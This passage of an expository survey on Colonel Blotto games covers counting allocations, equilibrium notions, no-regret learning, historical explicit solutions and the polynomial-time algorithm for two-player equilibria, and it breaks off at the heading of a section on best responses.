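# Colonel Blotto Games as a Benchmark for Computing Equilibria When the Action Set Is Exponentially Large

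## The game, the number of allocations, and what counts as solving it

In a Colonel Blotto game, each player secretly divides a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields. The players reveal their divisions at the same time, and whoever sent the most soldiers to a battlefield wins it. The French mathematician Émile Borel described the first version in 1921. Researchers have since used the game to model rivals who must spread a limited resource over separate contests, such as parties dividing campaign money among districts, firms dividing advertising budgets among markets, or the defender of a computer network and an attacker looking for its weakest machine. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, survey these uses for control engineers and suggest that their field has neglected the game mostly because it is hard to analyse.

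Computer scientists also study Blotto because it has too many actions to list. There are good general methods for finding equilibria when two players have directly opposed interests, but the classical ones start from a list of every action open to each player. In Blotto an action is a complete division of the army, and even a modest army can be divided in trillions of ways. An algorithm that solves Blotto at that size has to find an equilibrium without listing them all.

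### The rules

In the discrete game soldiers come in whole numbers. There are p players and k battlefields, and player i has a budget of nᵢ soldiers, or simply n when all budgets are equal. An allocation is a list aᵢ = (aᵢ₁, …, aᵢₖ) of non-negative whole numbers that add up to nᵢ, where aᵢⱼ is the number of soldiers player i sends to battlefield j. Winning battlefield j is worth vᵢⱼ to player i. Let Wⱼ be the set of players who sent the most soldiers to battlefield j. It often has a single member, and when it has several, the usual rule is equal splitting: each of them gets an equal share of the battlefield's value. Player i's payoff is then

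uᵢ(a) = Σⱼ vᵢⱼ / |Wⱼ|, summed over the battlefields j for which i belongs to Wⱼ.

Bichler and Ghosh (2026) set out this model in full generality in *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*. Suppose two players have 10 soldiers each and three battlefields are worth 1 apiece. The allocation (7, 2, 1) against (4, 3, 3) wins the first battlefield and loses the other two. If the losing player had moved two soldiers from the first battlefield to the second, (5, 4, 1) would have won the first two battlefields.

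The payoff is additive, meaning it is a sum over battlefields, and the outcome on each battlefield depends only on the soldiers sent there. Only the budget connects one battlefield with another.

Authors differ on details such as whether a player must use the whole army. Paarporn and Marden treat the budget as an upper limit, as do Bichler and Ghosh (2026) in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*. Bichler and Ghosh point out that holding soldiers back never helps, because a player can add the idle ones to some battlefield and do at least as well against every opposing allocation. The choice therefore changes the number of allocations but not what a player can achieve.

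Tie rules matter more because they determine whether the game is constant-sum. Under equal splitting, if the players agree on what each battlefield is worth, their payoffs always add up to the total value of all the battlefields. A battlefield to which nobody sends soldiers counts as a tie and is shared by everyone. The game is then constant-sum, and with two players, one side's gain is the other's loss. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski, 2024) studies a family of two-player games in which each player receives α/2 of a tied battlefield. Equal splitting is the case α = 1. When α = 0, both sides lose a tied battlefield, which is the rule Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein used in a 2012 experiment with 120 soldiers and 6 battlefields. If both players send 20 soldiers to every battlefield, each receives 3 under equal splitting and 0 under the experiment's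 rule. Under the latter rule, the total payoff depends on how many ties occur, so the game is not constant-sum and the standard equilibrium analysis does not automatically apply.

### Why no fixed allocation is safe

Suppose two players each have n soldiers to divide among three battlefields worth 1 each, and one player is known to favour the allocation (x, y, z), with z at least 2. The opponent can win the first two battlefields with the same number of soldiers by playing (x+1, y+1, z−2). When n is at least 4, every allocation puts at least two soldiers on some battlefield, so the opponent can beat any known allocation this way after renumbering the battlefields.

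It follows that no pair of fixed allocations can be an equilibrium. Each player could secure a payoff of 2 by answering the other in this way, so each would need at least 2 to be content, and there are only 3 points to share. (With three soldiers the argument fails. The allocation (1, 1, 1) is then perfectly safe, since no answer to it earns more than 1.5.)

*The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti, 2020) gives a version of the argument for infinitely divisible budgets and more than two battlefields. Starting from the opponent's allocation, a player can abandon one battlefield where the opponent has committed something, spread the freed resources over all the others, and win every one of those. With only two battlefields, equal budgets and equal battlefield values, every pair of allocations is a draw, because whoever sends more to one battlefield must send less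 to the other.

With three or more battlefields, players generally have to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over allocations, from which a player draws one in secret. Paarporn and Marden add that randomising has a practical purpose, because an adversary who can anticipate a fixed allocation can exploit it.

### Counting the allocations

A standard device called stars and bars gives the count. Write the n soldiers as a row of stars, and insert k − 1 bars to mark where one battlefield ends and the next begins. The allocation (7, 2, 1) becomes

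★★★★★★★|★★|★

Each allocation corresponds to exactly one row of n + k − 1 symbols, and each row to one allocation. Counting allocations therefore means counting the ways to choose which k − 1 positions hold the bars:

N = C(n+k−1, k−1).

Ten soldiers can be allocated across three battlefields in C(12, 2) = 12 · 11 / 2 = 66 ways. With six battlefields, there are C(15, 5) = 3,003 ways. With a hundred soldiers and ten battlefields, there are C(109, 9), or about 4.26 × 10¹².

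To see how fast N grows, write the binomial coefficient out as a product:

N = (n+1)(n+2) ⋯ (n+k−1) / (k−1)!

The numerator has k − 1 factors. When k is fixed and n is large, each factor is close to n, so N is approximately nᵏ⁻¹/(k−1)!. For a thousand soldiers on ten battlefields, this approximation is within 5 per cent.

Papers often give the order of growth as nᵏ instead. *Efficient Kernelized Learning in Polyhedral Games Beyond Full-Information* (Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues, 2025) does so for armies much larger than the number of battlefields. As an exact rate for fixed k, that exponent is one too high, because when a player must use the whole army, the numbers sent to the other battlefields determine the number sent to the last. If soldiers may stay behind, the exponent is k. The reserve then acts as an extra battlefield, so the count rises to C(n+k, k), which grows as nᵏ/k!.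 Ten soldiers on three battlefields then have 286 allocations.

For a hundred soldiers on ten battlefields, the looser upper bound nᵏ is 10²⁰, more than twenty million times the true count. This error matters little for the guarantees of the main learning algorithms, which involve the logarithm of N, because k log n and (k−1) log n are nearly the same.

### Exponential in what?

Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *From Duels to Battlefields*, describe the number of strategies, N, as exponential in the game's natural representation, though N is not exponential in every parameter of the game.

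For a fixed number of battlefields, the number of allocations N grows only polynomially in the number of soldiers n. With three battlefields, N = (n+1)(n+2)/2, so a thousand soldiers have 501,501 allocations, which a laptop can easily list. Likewise, as Bichler and Ghosh point out in their work on multiplayer games, no player has an exponentially large set of choices when the number of soldiers is constant. Three soldiers on a hundred battlefields, for example, have only 171,700 allocations.

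The number of allocations grows exponentially when the numbers of soldiers and battlefields increase together. Ten soldiers on ten battlefields have 92,378 allocations, and twenty on twenty have about 6.9 × 10¹⁰. When the two numbers are equal, adding one soldier and one battlefield multiplies the count by almost four.

N is also exponential in another sense, because it grows exponentially with the number of digits in n. Even with two battlefields, where N is n + 1, one more digit in the budget means about ten times as many allocations. Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, which is only seven digits when n is 1,000,000. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in n itself is therefore, strictly, only "pseudo-polynomial".

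Most work on the discrete game avoids the issue by convention. Bichler and Ghosh write budgets in unary, with one tally mark per soldier, because the natural descriptions of a mixed strategy are already that long. Stating the probability of sending 0, 1, 2, … or n soldiers to a single battlefield takes n + 1 numbers. Ahmadinejad and colleagues include a payoff table for every battlefield in the input, with an entry for each pair of troop counts, so their input also grows with the budgets. In both settings, "polynomial time" for the two-player game means polynomial in n and k.

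### The table of outcomes

General-purpose algorithms usually take a game as a table that lists the payoffs for every combination of actions. If each of p players has N allocations, the table has Nᵖ cells.

| Soldiers (n) | Battlefields (k) | Allocations per player (N) | Cells for two players (N²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 66 | 4,356 |
| 10 | 6 | 3,003 | 9,018,009 |
| 120 | 6 | 234,531,275 | about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |
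| 100 | 10 | about 4.26 × 10¹² | about 1.8 × 10²⁵ |

A computer that processed a billion items per second could list the 4.26 × 10¹² allocations in the last row in a little over an hour, but filling in the two-player table at the same speed would take nearly 600 million years. Adding players also increases the number of joint outcomes rapidly, even when each player has few choices. Ten players with 66 allocations each produce about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ joint outcomes. Yet each of these games can be specified with p budgets and at most p · k battlefield values.

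### Nash equilibrium and its approximations

A Nash equilibrium is a set of mixed strategies, one for each player and drawn from independently, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Write σ for the whole set and σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i. The condition is

uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(a′, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every allocation a′.

Checking deviations to single allocations is enough, because a mixed deviation's expected payoff is an average of its allocations' payoffs and so cannot exceed the highest of them. The discrete game has finitely many players and allocations, so John Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium.

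In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Because ε is an absolute amount, its significance depends on the scale of the payoffs, which Bichler and Ghosh normalise to lie between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01, no player can gain more than one hundredth of that range.

In a two-player constant-sum game, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, called the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that value on average, whatever the opponent does. If budgets are equal and the rules treat both sides alike, the value is half the total payoff. This guarantee disappears when there are more players or when interests are not strictly opposed, and finding a Nash equilibrium can then become PPAD-hard, a technical sense of intractable.

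A solution also needs a usable form, since a list of N probabilities is useless if N is in the trillions. For the version with divisible budgets, Bichler and Ghosh require a finite description of each strategy and a sampler, which is a procedure that draws allocations from the strategy and satisfies the budget constraint on every draw. This standard is also sensible for the discrete game.

An algorithm needs to find only one equilibrium to solve the game, not all of them. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski show that in the game with 120 soldiers and 6 battlefields, any allocation that sends at most 40 soldiers to each battlefield is part of some equilibrium strategy.

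### Coarse correlated equilibrium

For games with many players, researchers often settle for a weaker notion, the coarse correlated equilibrium or CCE. Imagine a coordinator who draws a complete set of allocations, one per player, from a joint distribution σ and tells each player which one to use. The draws for different players may depend on each other. Before the draw, each player may either accept whatever comes or commit to one fixed allocation a′. The distribution is an ε-CCE if no such commitment gains more than ε on average:

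E(uᵢ(a)) ≥ E(uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)) − ε for every player i and every a′,

where E is the average over allocations a that the coordinator draws from σ. Setting ε = 0 gives an exact CCE. Every Nash equilibrium is one, with a coordinator who draws for each player independently.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a weak notion because players must decide whether to deviate before they see the draw. Suppose two players each have 10 soldiers and three equal battlefields, and a coordinator draws one allocation from a Nash equilibrium strategy and gives it to both. Every battlefield is tied, and each player earns 1.5. A player who commits to a different allocation in advance faces an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy, and so cannot expect more than 1.5. This is therefore an exact CCE. But a player who sees the drawn allocation (x, y, z) before deciding can beat it by taking two soldiers from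 one battlefield and adding one to each of the others, as in (x+1, y+1, z−2). *Sampling Equilibria* (Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) explains that the notion suits situations in which players must commit up front and cannot deviate after the draw.

### From low regret to equilibrium

The appeal of CCEs is that learning algorithms find them almost for free. Suppose the players play the game T times, and let aᵗ be the full set of allocations in round t. Player i's regret is the difference between what the best single allocation would have earned over all the rounds, against the same opposing play, and what the player actually earned:

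Regᵢ = maxₐ′ Σₜ uᵢ(a′, aᵗ₋ᵢ) − Σₜ uᵢ(aᵗ).

A no-regret algorithm is one that drives the average, Regᵢ/T, towards zero as T grows, whatever the other players do.

Now let σ be the record of play, treated as a joint distribution: pick one of the T rounds at random, and have everyone repeat what they did in that round. If player i commits to a′ instead, the average gain is

(1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(a′, aᵗ₋ᵢ) − (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(aᵗ) ≤ Regᵢ/T.

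So if every player's average regret is at most ε, the record of play is an ε-CCE. The proof doesn't use the rules of Blotto, and it works for any number of players.

In a two-player constant-sum game, the same record yields an approximate Nash equilibrium. Let c be the constant total payoff, U player 1's average payoff over the T rounds, and ε₁ and ε₂ nonnegative upper bounds on the two players' average regrets. Let x̄ be the mixed strategy that picks one of player 1's T recorded allocations at random, and ȳ the corresponding strategy for player 2. From here on, the two players draw independently from x̄ and ȳ.

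Player 1's low regret means that no fixed allocation a′ does much better than U against player 2's record:

u₁(a′, ȳ) ≤ U + ε₁.

Player 2 earned c − U on average, so low regret on that side means u₂(x̄, b′) ≤ c − U + ε₂ for every allocation b′. Because the payoffs add up to c, this is also a floor under player 1's payoff, u₁(x̄, b′) ≥ U − ε₂. The floor holds against every b′, and hence against the mixture ȳ as well. Putting the inequalities together,

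u₁(a′, ȳ) ≤ u₁(x̄, ȳ) + ε₁ + ε₂.

Player 1 can gain at most ε₁ + ε₂ by deviating, and swapping the players' roles gives the same bound for player 2. So x̄ and ȳ form an (ε₁ + ε₂)-Nash equilibrium. The argument uses the constant sum only once, to turn an upper bound on player 2's payoff into a lower bound on player 1's. This step fails with three players, because an upper bound on one player's payoff does not give a lower bound on either of the others'.

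Beaglehole and colleagues state the two-player result using the larger of the two average regrets, whereas this argument gives their sum. The sum is safer because some constant-sum games attain it, but a factor of two changes only the constants in the paper's running times.

The record can also serve as the output, since it is a list of only T allocations per player and is easy to sample from. T need not be large, because the standard no-regret algorithm, multiplicative weights, needs a number of rounds proportional to log N for a given accuracy, and the natural logarithm of 4.26 × 10¹² is only about 29. The difficulty is the computation in each round, because a plain implementation keeps a separate weight for each of the N allocations.

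### Payoffs depend only on marginals

What rescues the computation is the additive payoff. Fix the opponents' mixed strategies, and let wᵢⱼ(s) be the share of battlefield j that player i can expect after sending s soldiers there. With two players and equal splitting this is easy to write down:

wᵢⱼ(s) = Pr(opponent sends fewer than s) + ½ Pr(opponent sends exactly s).

With more players the expression is longer, but it still needs only the distribution of each opponent's soldiers on battlefield j. Since the payoff is a sum over battlefields, so is its average:

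uᵢ = Σⱼ vᵢⱼ Σₛ Pr(aᵢⱼ = s) · wᵢⱼ(s).

Player i's strategy appears here only through its marginal distributions, which give the probability of sending s soldiers to battlefield j, for each j and s. Given these probabilities, how the player combines the numbers across battlefields has no effect on anybody's expected payoff.

For example, with three soldiers and three battlefields, a player could choose uniformly among all six orderings of (0, 1, 2), or among only (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Under both strategies, each battlefield receives 0, 1 or 2 soldiers with probability one third each, so switching between them changes neither player's expected payoff, whatever the opponent plays.

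Fully describing a mixed strategy for a hundred soldiers on ten battlefields takes 4.26 × 10¹² probabilities, while describing its marginals takes only k(n+1) = 1,010.

This works only if two conditions hold. First, players must draw their allocations independently, as they do in a Nash equilibrium. Under a correlated distribution such as a CCE, payoffs depend on how the players' numbers on the same battlefield vary together. Second, the payoff must be additive across battlefields. A popular variant rewards only the player who wins the most battlefields, so the payoff depends on how a player's wins coincide. For example, a player with an even chance on each of three battlefields could win a majority half the time or three quarters of the time.

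The budget is the remaining difficulty, because not every set of marginals comes from a real strategy. For example, with two soldiers and two battlefields, the first battlefield might receive 0 or 2 soldiers with equal probability while the second always receives 1. The total averages 2, but every draw uses either 1 soldier or 3, so no mixed strategy has these marginals. Ahmadinejad and colleagues prove that the marginals that do come from real strategies form a convex polyhedron with only k(n+1) coordinates but exponentially many corners and faces.

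## 1921 to 2021: equilibria constructed by hand

For most of the game's history there was no efficient algorithm for Blotto, and mathematicians solved it one family of cases at a time. They usually started by looking for a marginal distribution on each battlefield that gives the opponent nothing to exploit, since expected payoffs depend only on the marginals. They then looked for a coupling, a joint distribution that has those marginals and respects the budget on every draw. This second step is usually harder. The economist Roger Myerson, who modelled elections with a Blotto-like game in 1993, avoided this step by weakening the budget constraint, according to Boix-Adserà and colleagues.

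Most of these solutions are for the continuous game, in which budgets are infinitely divisible. Ties then have probability zero under the equilibrium strategies described below, except where noted.

### Three battlefields and equal budgets

Borel's 1921 paper did not solve the game in general. In 1938, Borel and Jean Ville published an equilibrium for three equal battlefields and equal budgets. Paarporn and Marden date this solution to 1921, but most other histories give 1938. Gross and Wagner extended the solution in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (1950), a RAND memorandum for the US Air Force that introduced Colonel Blotto by name.

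Let each budget be 1 and each battlefield be worth 1. In the equilibrium, the amount a player sends to each battlefield is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/3. Against such an opponent, sending x to a battlefield wins it with probability 3x/2 if x is at most 2/3, and with certainty if x is larger. Either way the probability is at most 3x/2, so any allocation (x₁, x₂, x₃) earns at most

(3/2)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = 3/2.

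If both players use these marginals, each earns exactly 3/2 by symmetry. No deviation can earn more, so this is an equilibrium.

The three draws must still be coupled so that they always total 1. Independent draws from [0, 2/3] total 1 on average, but a single set can total anything from 0 to 2. Gross and Wagner couple the draws geometrically by inscribing a circle in an equilateral triangle and placing a hemisphere on the circle. They pick a point uniformly at random on the hemisphere's surface and project it straight down into the triangle. They then divide the army in proportion to the projected point's distances from the three sides.

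The budget constraint holds because the three distances always add up to the triangle's height, which is 3r if the circle has radius r. The marginals are right because the surface area of a sphere between two parallel planes depends only on the distance between them, a fact known since Archimedes. The distance from the point to any one side is therefore uniform between 0 and 2r, or 2/3 of the height.

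Many other couplings work equally well. Gross and Wagner describe one on the hexagon of allocations that send at most 2/3 to any battlefield, with a density that rises steadily from zero at the centre to a maximum at the edge. They then replace the hexagon with six smaller copies, which together cover two thirds of its area and leave the marginals unchanged. Repeating this step gives equilibrium strategies that use an arbitrarily small share of the triangle's area. Weinstein's *Two notes on the blotto game* gives a coupling confined to a one-dimensional set of allocations, which has zero area.

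The hemisphere construction also works for three battlefields of different values. The triangle's sides are then proportional to the values, and the player divides the army in proportion to the areas of the three triangles that the point forms with the sides. If one battlefield is worth at least as much as the other two together, no proper triangle exists, and both players send their whole armies there. For k > 3 battlefields of equal value, a regular polygon replaces the triangle, and the marginals are uniform on [0, 2/k]. A follow-up memorandum, *The Symmetric Blotto Game* (1950), gives a construction for the general symmetric case.

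### Unequal budgets

Gross and Wagner also solved every two-battlefield game, including those with unequal budgets. Suppose the budgets are 10 and 7 and both battlefields are worth 1. By their formulas, the stronger player can choose at random among (2, 8), (5, 5) and (8, 2), and the weaker among (0, 7), (3.5, 3.5) and (7, 0). The stronger player wins both battlefields in one of every three pairings, and each player wins one in the rest, so the weaker player earns 2/3 on average.

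The game with three or more battlefields and unequal budgets remained unsolved until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson found the equilibrium payoffs for equally valuable battlefields. Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry, in *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*, restate the main case with a short proof. Let k be the number of battlefields, and let the stronger player's budget be 1 and the weaker player's be t, with t larger than 2/k. In equilibrium, the amount the stronger player sends to each battlefield is uniformly distributed on [0, 2/k]. The weaker player sends nothing to a given battlefield with probability 1 − t, and otherwise sends an amount uniformly distributed on [0, 2/k].

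The earlier argument still applies. If the weaker player sends x to a battlefield, it wins there with probability at most kx/2, so it earns at most kt/2 in total. If the stronger player sends x, it wins with probability at most (1 − t) + t · kx/2, so it earns at most k − kt/2 in total. These limits sum to k, the total value of the battlefields, so neither player can improve. Roberson used copulas, functions that describe how variables with given marginals depend on one another, to prove that a suitable coupling exists.

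This strategy requires the condition on t because the weaker player must sometimes send nearly 2/k to a single battlefield. If t lies between 1/(k−1) and 2/k, the weaker player instead leaves each battlefield empty with probability 1 − 2/k and otherwise sends an amount uniform on [0, t], so they contest two battlefields on average. In *Errata*, Roberson (2010) gives the payoffs for this range and withdraws an earlier claim that the stronger player's marginals are unique there. With ten battlefields and 15 per cent of the opponent's budget, the weaker player wins 0.67 battlefields on average, compared with 0.75 under the simpler formula kt/2.

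Schwartz and colleagues extend the main case to battlefields of different values. Each player divides the budget among groups of equally valuable battlefields in proportion to each group's total value, then randomises within each group as in Roberson's construction. This requires at least three battlefields of each value, and more if the budgets are very unequal.

### A budget that holds only on average

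Finding the marginals is itself a game, which Hart (2008) named General Lotto in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*. Myerson and others had studied versions of it earlier. Each player chooses a distribution for every battlefield and has to stay within budget only on average. With a budget of 1 and two battlefields, a player could send 1 to both half the time and 0 to both otherwise. Blotto forbids this because sending 1 to both exceeds the budget.

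Every Blotto strategy is allowed in General Lotto, but not the reverse. A Lotto equilibrium therefore gives a Blotto equilibrium if its marginals have couplings that respect the budgets, because any deviation available in Blotto was also available in Lotto and was not profitable there.

Some Lotto equilibria have no such coupling. With one battlefield and a budget of 1 for each player, Lotto players send an amount drawn uniformly from [0, 2], while Blotto players can only send their whole army and tie. Boix-Adserà and colleagues observe that Lotto approximates Blotto well when there are many battlefields, since random totals then stay close to their average, but poorly when there are few.

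### Whole soldiers

Hart used this approach to solve the discrete game when both players have the same number of soldiers and all battlefields are worth the same. It is simplest when the number of soldiers is a multiple of the number of battlefields, n = mk. One good marginal is then uniform over the even numbers 0, 2, …, 2m. Under equal splitting, sending s soldiers against it earns (s+1)/(2m+2), up to a maximum of 1. Any allocation therefore earns at most

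(n + k)/(2m + 2) = k/2,

which is half the total. Another good marginal is uniform over the odd numbers 1, 3, …, 2m − 1.

Which of the two marginals a player can use depends on parity. A sum of even numbers is even, so the first marginal requires an even n. The second requires n and k to have the same parity. When n is a multiple of k, at least one of these conditions holds, and Hart showed that the necessary couplings exist.

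Dziubiński (2025) writes the couplings out as short tables in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*. With six soldiers and three battlefields, a player can send 0, 2 and 4 soldiers in random order. With a hundred soldiers and ten battlefields, the player can pair up the battlefields and give each pair 20 soldiers, sending a random even number from 0 to 20 to one battlefield and the rest to the other. This larger game has 4.26 × 10¹² allocations, but a person could play an exact equilibrium strategy by drawing slips of paper.

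Hart's solution also covers equal budgets that are not multiples of k, and unequal budgets whose averages per battlefield lie between the same two whole numbers, such as 109 and 101 soldiers on ten battlefields.

### More than two players

Boix-Adserà and colleagues introduced the multiplayer game in 2020 and published the paper in a journal in 2021. They assume that budgets are equal and divisible, and look for equilibria in which all p players use the same strategy. Battlefields may differ in value, but each is worth the same to every player. The value of battlefield j is vⱼ, and the total value is V.

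The uniform marginals from the two-player game do not give an equilibrium with three players. Suppose three players compete for three battlefields worth 1 each, and two of them send an amount uniform on [0, 2/3] to every battlefield. The third player must beat both to win a battlefield, so sending x ≤ 2/3 wins it with probability (3x/2)². This favors concentrating forces. The allocation (2/3, 1/3, 0) wins the first battlefield for certain and the second with probability 1/4, for an expected total of 1.25, which is more than the fair share of 1. The hemisphere construction produces these same marginals, so it cannot be used directly.

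The correct marginals make the largest of the p − 1 opposing amounts uniform. Player i sends pvⱼ/V times a random number X to battlefield j, where X lies between 0 and 1 and satisfies

Pr(X ≤ x) = x^(1/(p−1)).

This is a beta distribution with parameters 1/(p−1) and 1. The probability that all p − 1 opponents draw a value of X below x is x, because the exponents cancel. Sending y to battlefield j therefore wins at most yV/p on average, so a whole budget of 1 wins at most V/p, an equal share of the total. X is uniform with two players. With more players, most amounts are small and a few are large. Half of all draws of X fall below 1/4 with three players and below 1/8 with four.

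Boix-Adserà and colleagues found two ways to couple these marginals. One works for any number of players, provided the battlefields can be sorted into p groups of equal total value. The player draws p random shares that sum to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal 1/(p−1), which gives each share the required beta distribution. The player then assigns one share to each group and divides it among the group's battlefields in proportion to their values. The player can draw the shares by generating p independent gamma variables and dividing each by their sum, so sampling an allocation takes time proportional to the number of battlefields.

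The other coupling is for three players and works whenever no battlefield is worth more than a third of the total. With three equal battlefields, the player picks a random point on a sphere of radius 1 and sends the square of each coordinate to a different battlefield. The squares add up to 1 because the point is on the sphere. By the same property of spheres that Gross and Wagner used, each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, so its square has the required distribution.

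For more than three battlefields, the algorithm replaces the three axes with k vectors, one per battlefield, and squares the point's projection onto each. It starts with three vectors of length 1 and k − 3 of length zero, and rotates them in pairs until each squared length is 3vⱼ/V. These rotations keep the sum of the squared projections at 1. The procedure again takes time proportional to k.

This method depends on the sphere looking the same from every direction. With four players, the corresponding surface consists of the points whose coordinates, cubed in absolute value, add up to 1, and it lacks that symmetry. The paper therefore left open the case of four or more players when the battlefields do not split into equal groups, such as four players on six equal battlefields.

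The paper also solves a small discrete game, Boolean Blotto, in which a player can send either one soldier or none to each battlefield. With two players, both should simply choose the most valuable battlefields, but with more players, crowding matters. Suppose everyone has one soldier and there are two battlefields, worth 1 and 1/4. With up to five players, all choose the more valuable battlefield, but with six or more, each sometimes chooses the other, because the chance of taking it alone is worth more than a small share of the more valuable one.

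The equilibrium gives each battlefield a probability of receiving a soldier, and these probabilities add up to the budget. To sample an allocation, the player lays intervals of those lengths end to end, picks a random point between 0 and 1, and marks that point and every point a whole number further along. Each battlefield whose interval contains a mark receives a soldier. The number of marks always equals the budget. The probabilities have no known closed formula, but a binary search approximates them quickly.

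*Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* (Jayanti, 2021) replaces the list of battlefields with a continuous territory, such as an interval or the surface of a sphere. Each player chooses how much force to apply at every point and wins the points where they apply more than any other player. One measure gives the value of each region, and another gives the resources needed to apply force there.

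The Dirichlet method carries over whenever the territory can be cut into p parts of equal value. This is always possible for an interval, but not always for a finite set of battlefields. If the territory is the interval from 0 to 1, with value and cost spread evenly, a player cuts it into p equal pieces and applies force pXᵢ throughout piece i, where the Xᵢ are the random shares. Jayanti also proves that the resulting marginals are the only possible ones for an interval equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy and treat every point alike.

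### How far explicit solutions reach

Dziubiński's paper is the furthest advance so far on the discrete game with unequal armies. It considers two players and equally valuable battlefields. Suppose the stronger player has n₁ soldiers and the weaker n₂, and let m be n₁/k rounded down and R the remainder. If R is not zero, n₂ is even, and n₂ lies between 2m and km, the weaker player wins on average

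(k/2) · n₂(n₁ + k − 2R) / ((n₁ − R)(n₁ + k − R))

battlefields, after converting the paper's formula to the scoring used here. With 10 soldiers against 8 on three battlefields, this is 11/9, or about 1.222. If the budgets were divisible it would be 1.2. The weaker player benefits slightly because the stronger one cannot divide 10 soldiers evenly.

The next table shows which three-battlefield games against 10 soldiers have explicit solutions.

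| Weaker player's soldiers | Explicit solution | Battlefields won by the weaker player, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hart | 1.5 |
| 9 | Dziubiński | 1.361 |
| 8 | Dziubiński | 1.222 |
| 7 | Dziubiński | 1.056 |
| 6 | Dziubiński | 0.917 |
| 4 or 5 | none | no general formula |
| 3 | Dziubiński | 0.333 |
| 1 or 2 | trivial | 0 |

The values for 7 and 9 soldiers are corrected here because the paper's formula for odd armies appears to use a maximum where it should use a minimum. As printed, the formula gives a player with 7 soldiers only 1.042 battlefields, but that player can guarantee 1.056 by choosing (0, 1, 6), (0, 2, 5) or (0, 3, 4) with equal probability and shuffling the numbers.

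A computer can easily solve the games with 4 or 5 soldiers, since the stronger player has only 66 allocations, but a formula that covers this range for every number of soldiers is missing. The paper also lists six exceptions on three battlefields, such as 7 soldiers against 5. Its constructions are compact where they apply. For example, a strategy for 100 soldiers on ten battlefields needs a list of at most 110 allocations, each of which the player shuffles across the battlefields before use.

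All these discrete two-player solutions require the battlefields to have equal value, because shuffling an allocation is harmless only if the battlefields are interchangeable. Suppose there are a hundred soldiers and ten battlefields, and one battlefield is worth 2 instead of 1. Against the pairing strategy, an opponent can send 21 soldiers to that battlefield and win it every time, then spread the other 79 over the remaining nine and win about 4 more on average. The total of about 6 is more than half the available value, which is 5.5, so the pairing strategy is no longer an equilibrium.

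The continuous solutions allow more varied values, but rounding their allocations to whole soldiers creates ties and changes the marginals, so the result may not be an exact equilibrium. There is also no general method for constructing couplings. Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that even deciding whether given discrete marginals have a coupling that respects a budget is NP-hard, and they left the multiplayer game with whole soldiers as an open problem.

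## 2016 to 2019: exact equilibria for two players in polynomial time

The hand-built solutions leave gaps wherever battlefields differ in value or the armies are awkwardly matched. Yet a standard method covers every finite two-player constant-sum game. Let qₓ be the probability that player 1 chooses allocation x, and let U be a payoff that player 1 can guarantee. The best strategy then solves this problem:

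maximise U, subject to Σₓ qₓ u₁(x, y) ≥ U for every allocation y of the opponent,

where the probabilities qₓ are non-negative and add up to 1. This is a linear program, meaning that both the goal and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. By the minimax theorem, its solution is an equilibrium strategy.

The linear program is too large to solve directly because it has one variable for each of player 1's allocations and one constraint for each of the opponent's. With a hundred soldiers on each side and ten battlefields, it has 4.26 × 10¹² of each. Operations researchers had proposed ways to approximate Blotto solutions since the 1960s, but Dziubiński notes that none of these early papers dealt with computational complexity. In 2016 Ahmadinejad and colleagues gave the first algorithm that finds an exact equilibrium in time polynomial in the numbers of soldiers and battlefields.

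### A smaller program with too many constraints

Their first step is to describe a mixed strategy by its marginals. Let x̂ⱼₛ be the probability that player 1 sends s soldiers to battlefield j, and define ŷⱼₜ in the same way for the opponent. If uⱼ(s, t) is what player 1 earns on battlefield j from s soldiers against t, the expected payoff is

u₁(x̂, ŷ) = Σⱼ Σₛ Σₜ x̂ⱼₛ ŷⱼₜ uⱼ(s, t).

This expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each player's marginals when the other's are fixed. The numbers uⱼ(s, t) can be anything, so the method doesn't require the winner to take the whole battlefield.

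The new program again maximises U, but its variables are U and the k(n+1) entries of x̂, so the example has 1,011 variables instead of trillions. It still has far too many constraints. One set requires u₁(x̂, ŷ) ≥ U for every allocation of the opponent, and another requires x̂ to come from an actual mixed strategy, which takes exponentially many inequalities when written in terms of marginals alone.

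The ellipsoid method can solve such a program without listing the constraints. It starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) large enough to contain a solution, and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method cuts the ellipsoid along that constraint, discards the half that cannot contain a solution, and wraps a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. The number of rounds depends on the number of variables, not the number of constraints. The method needs only a separation oracle, a routine that either confirms that a point satisfies every constraint or returns a constraint that the point violates.

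For the payoff constraints, the oracle computes a best response. Given x̂ and U, it finds the opponent's allocation that minimizes player 1's payoff. If that payoff is at least U, every payoff constraint holds. Otherwise, the constraint for that allocation is violated.

Checking that x̂ comes from a real strategy takes more work. If x̂ doesn't come from one, some linear scoring rule, which assigns points to each pair of battlefield and soldier count, gives x̂ a higher score than any real allocation. Finding such a rule means solving another linear program with a constraint for every allocation, so Ahmadinejad and colleagues run a second ellipsoid method inside the first. The inner method has to find the allocation with the highest score, which is the best-response problem with points in place of payoffs.

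### The best response, one battlefield at a time

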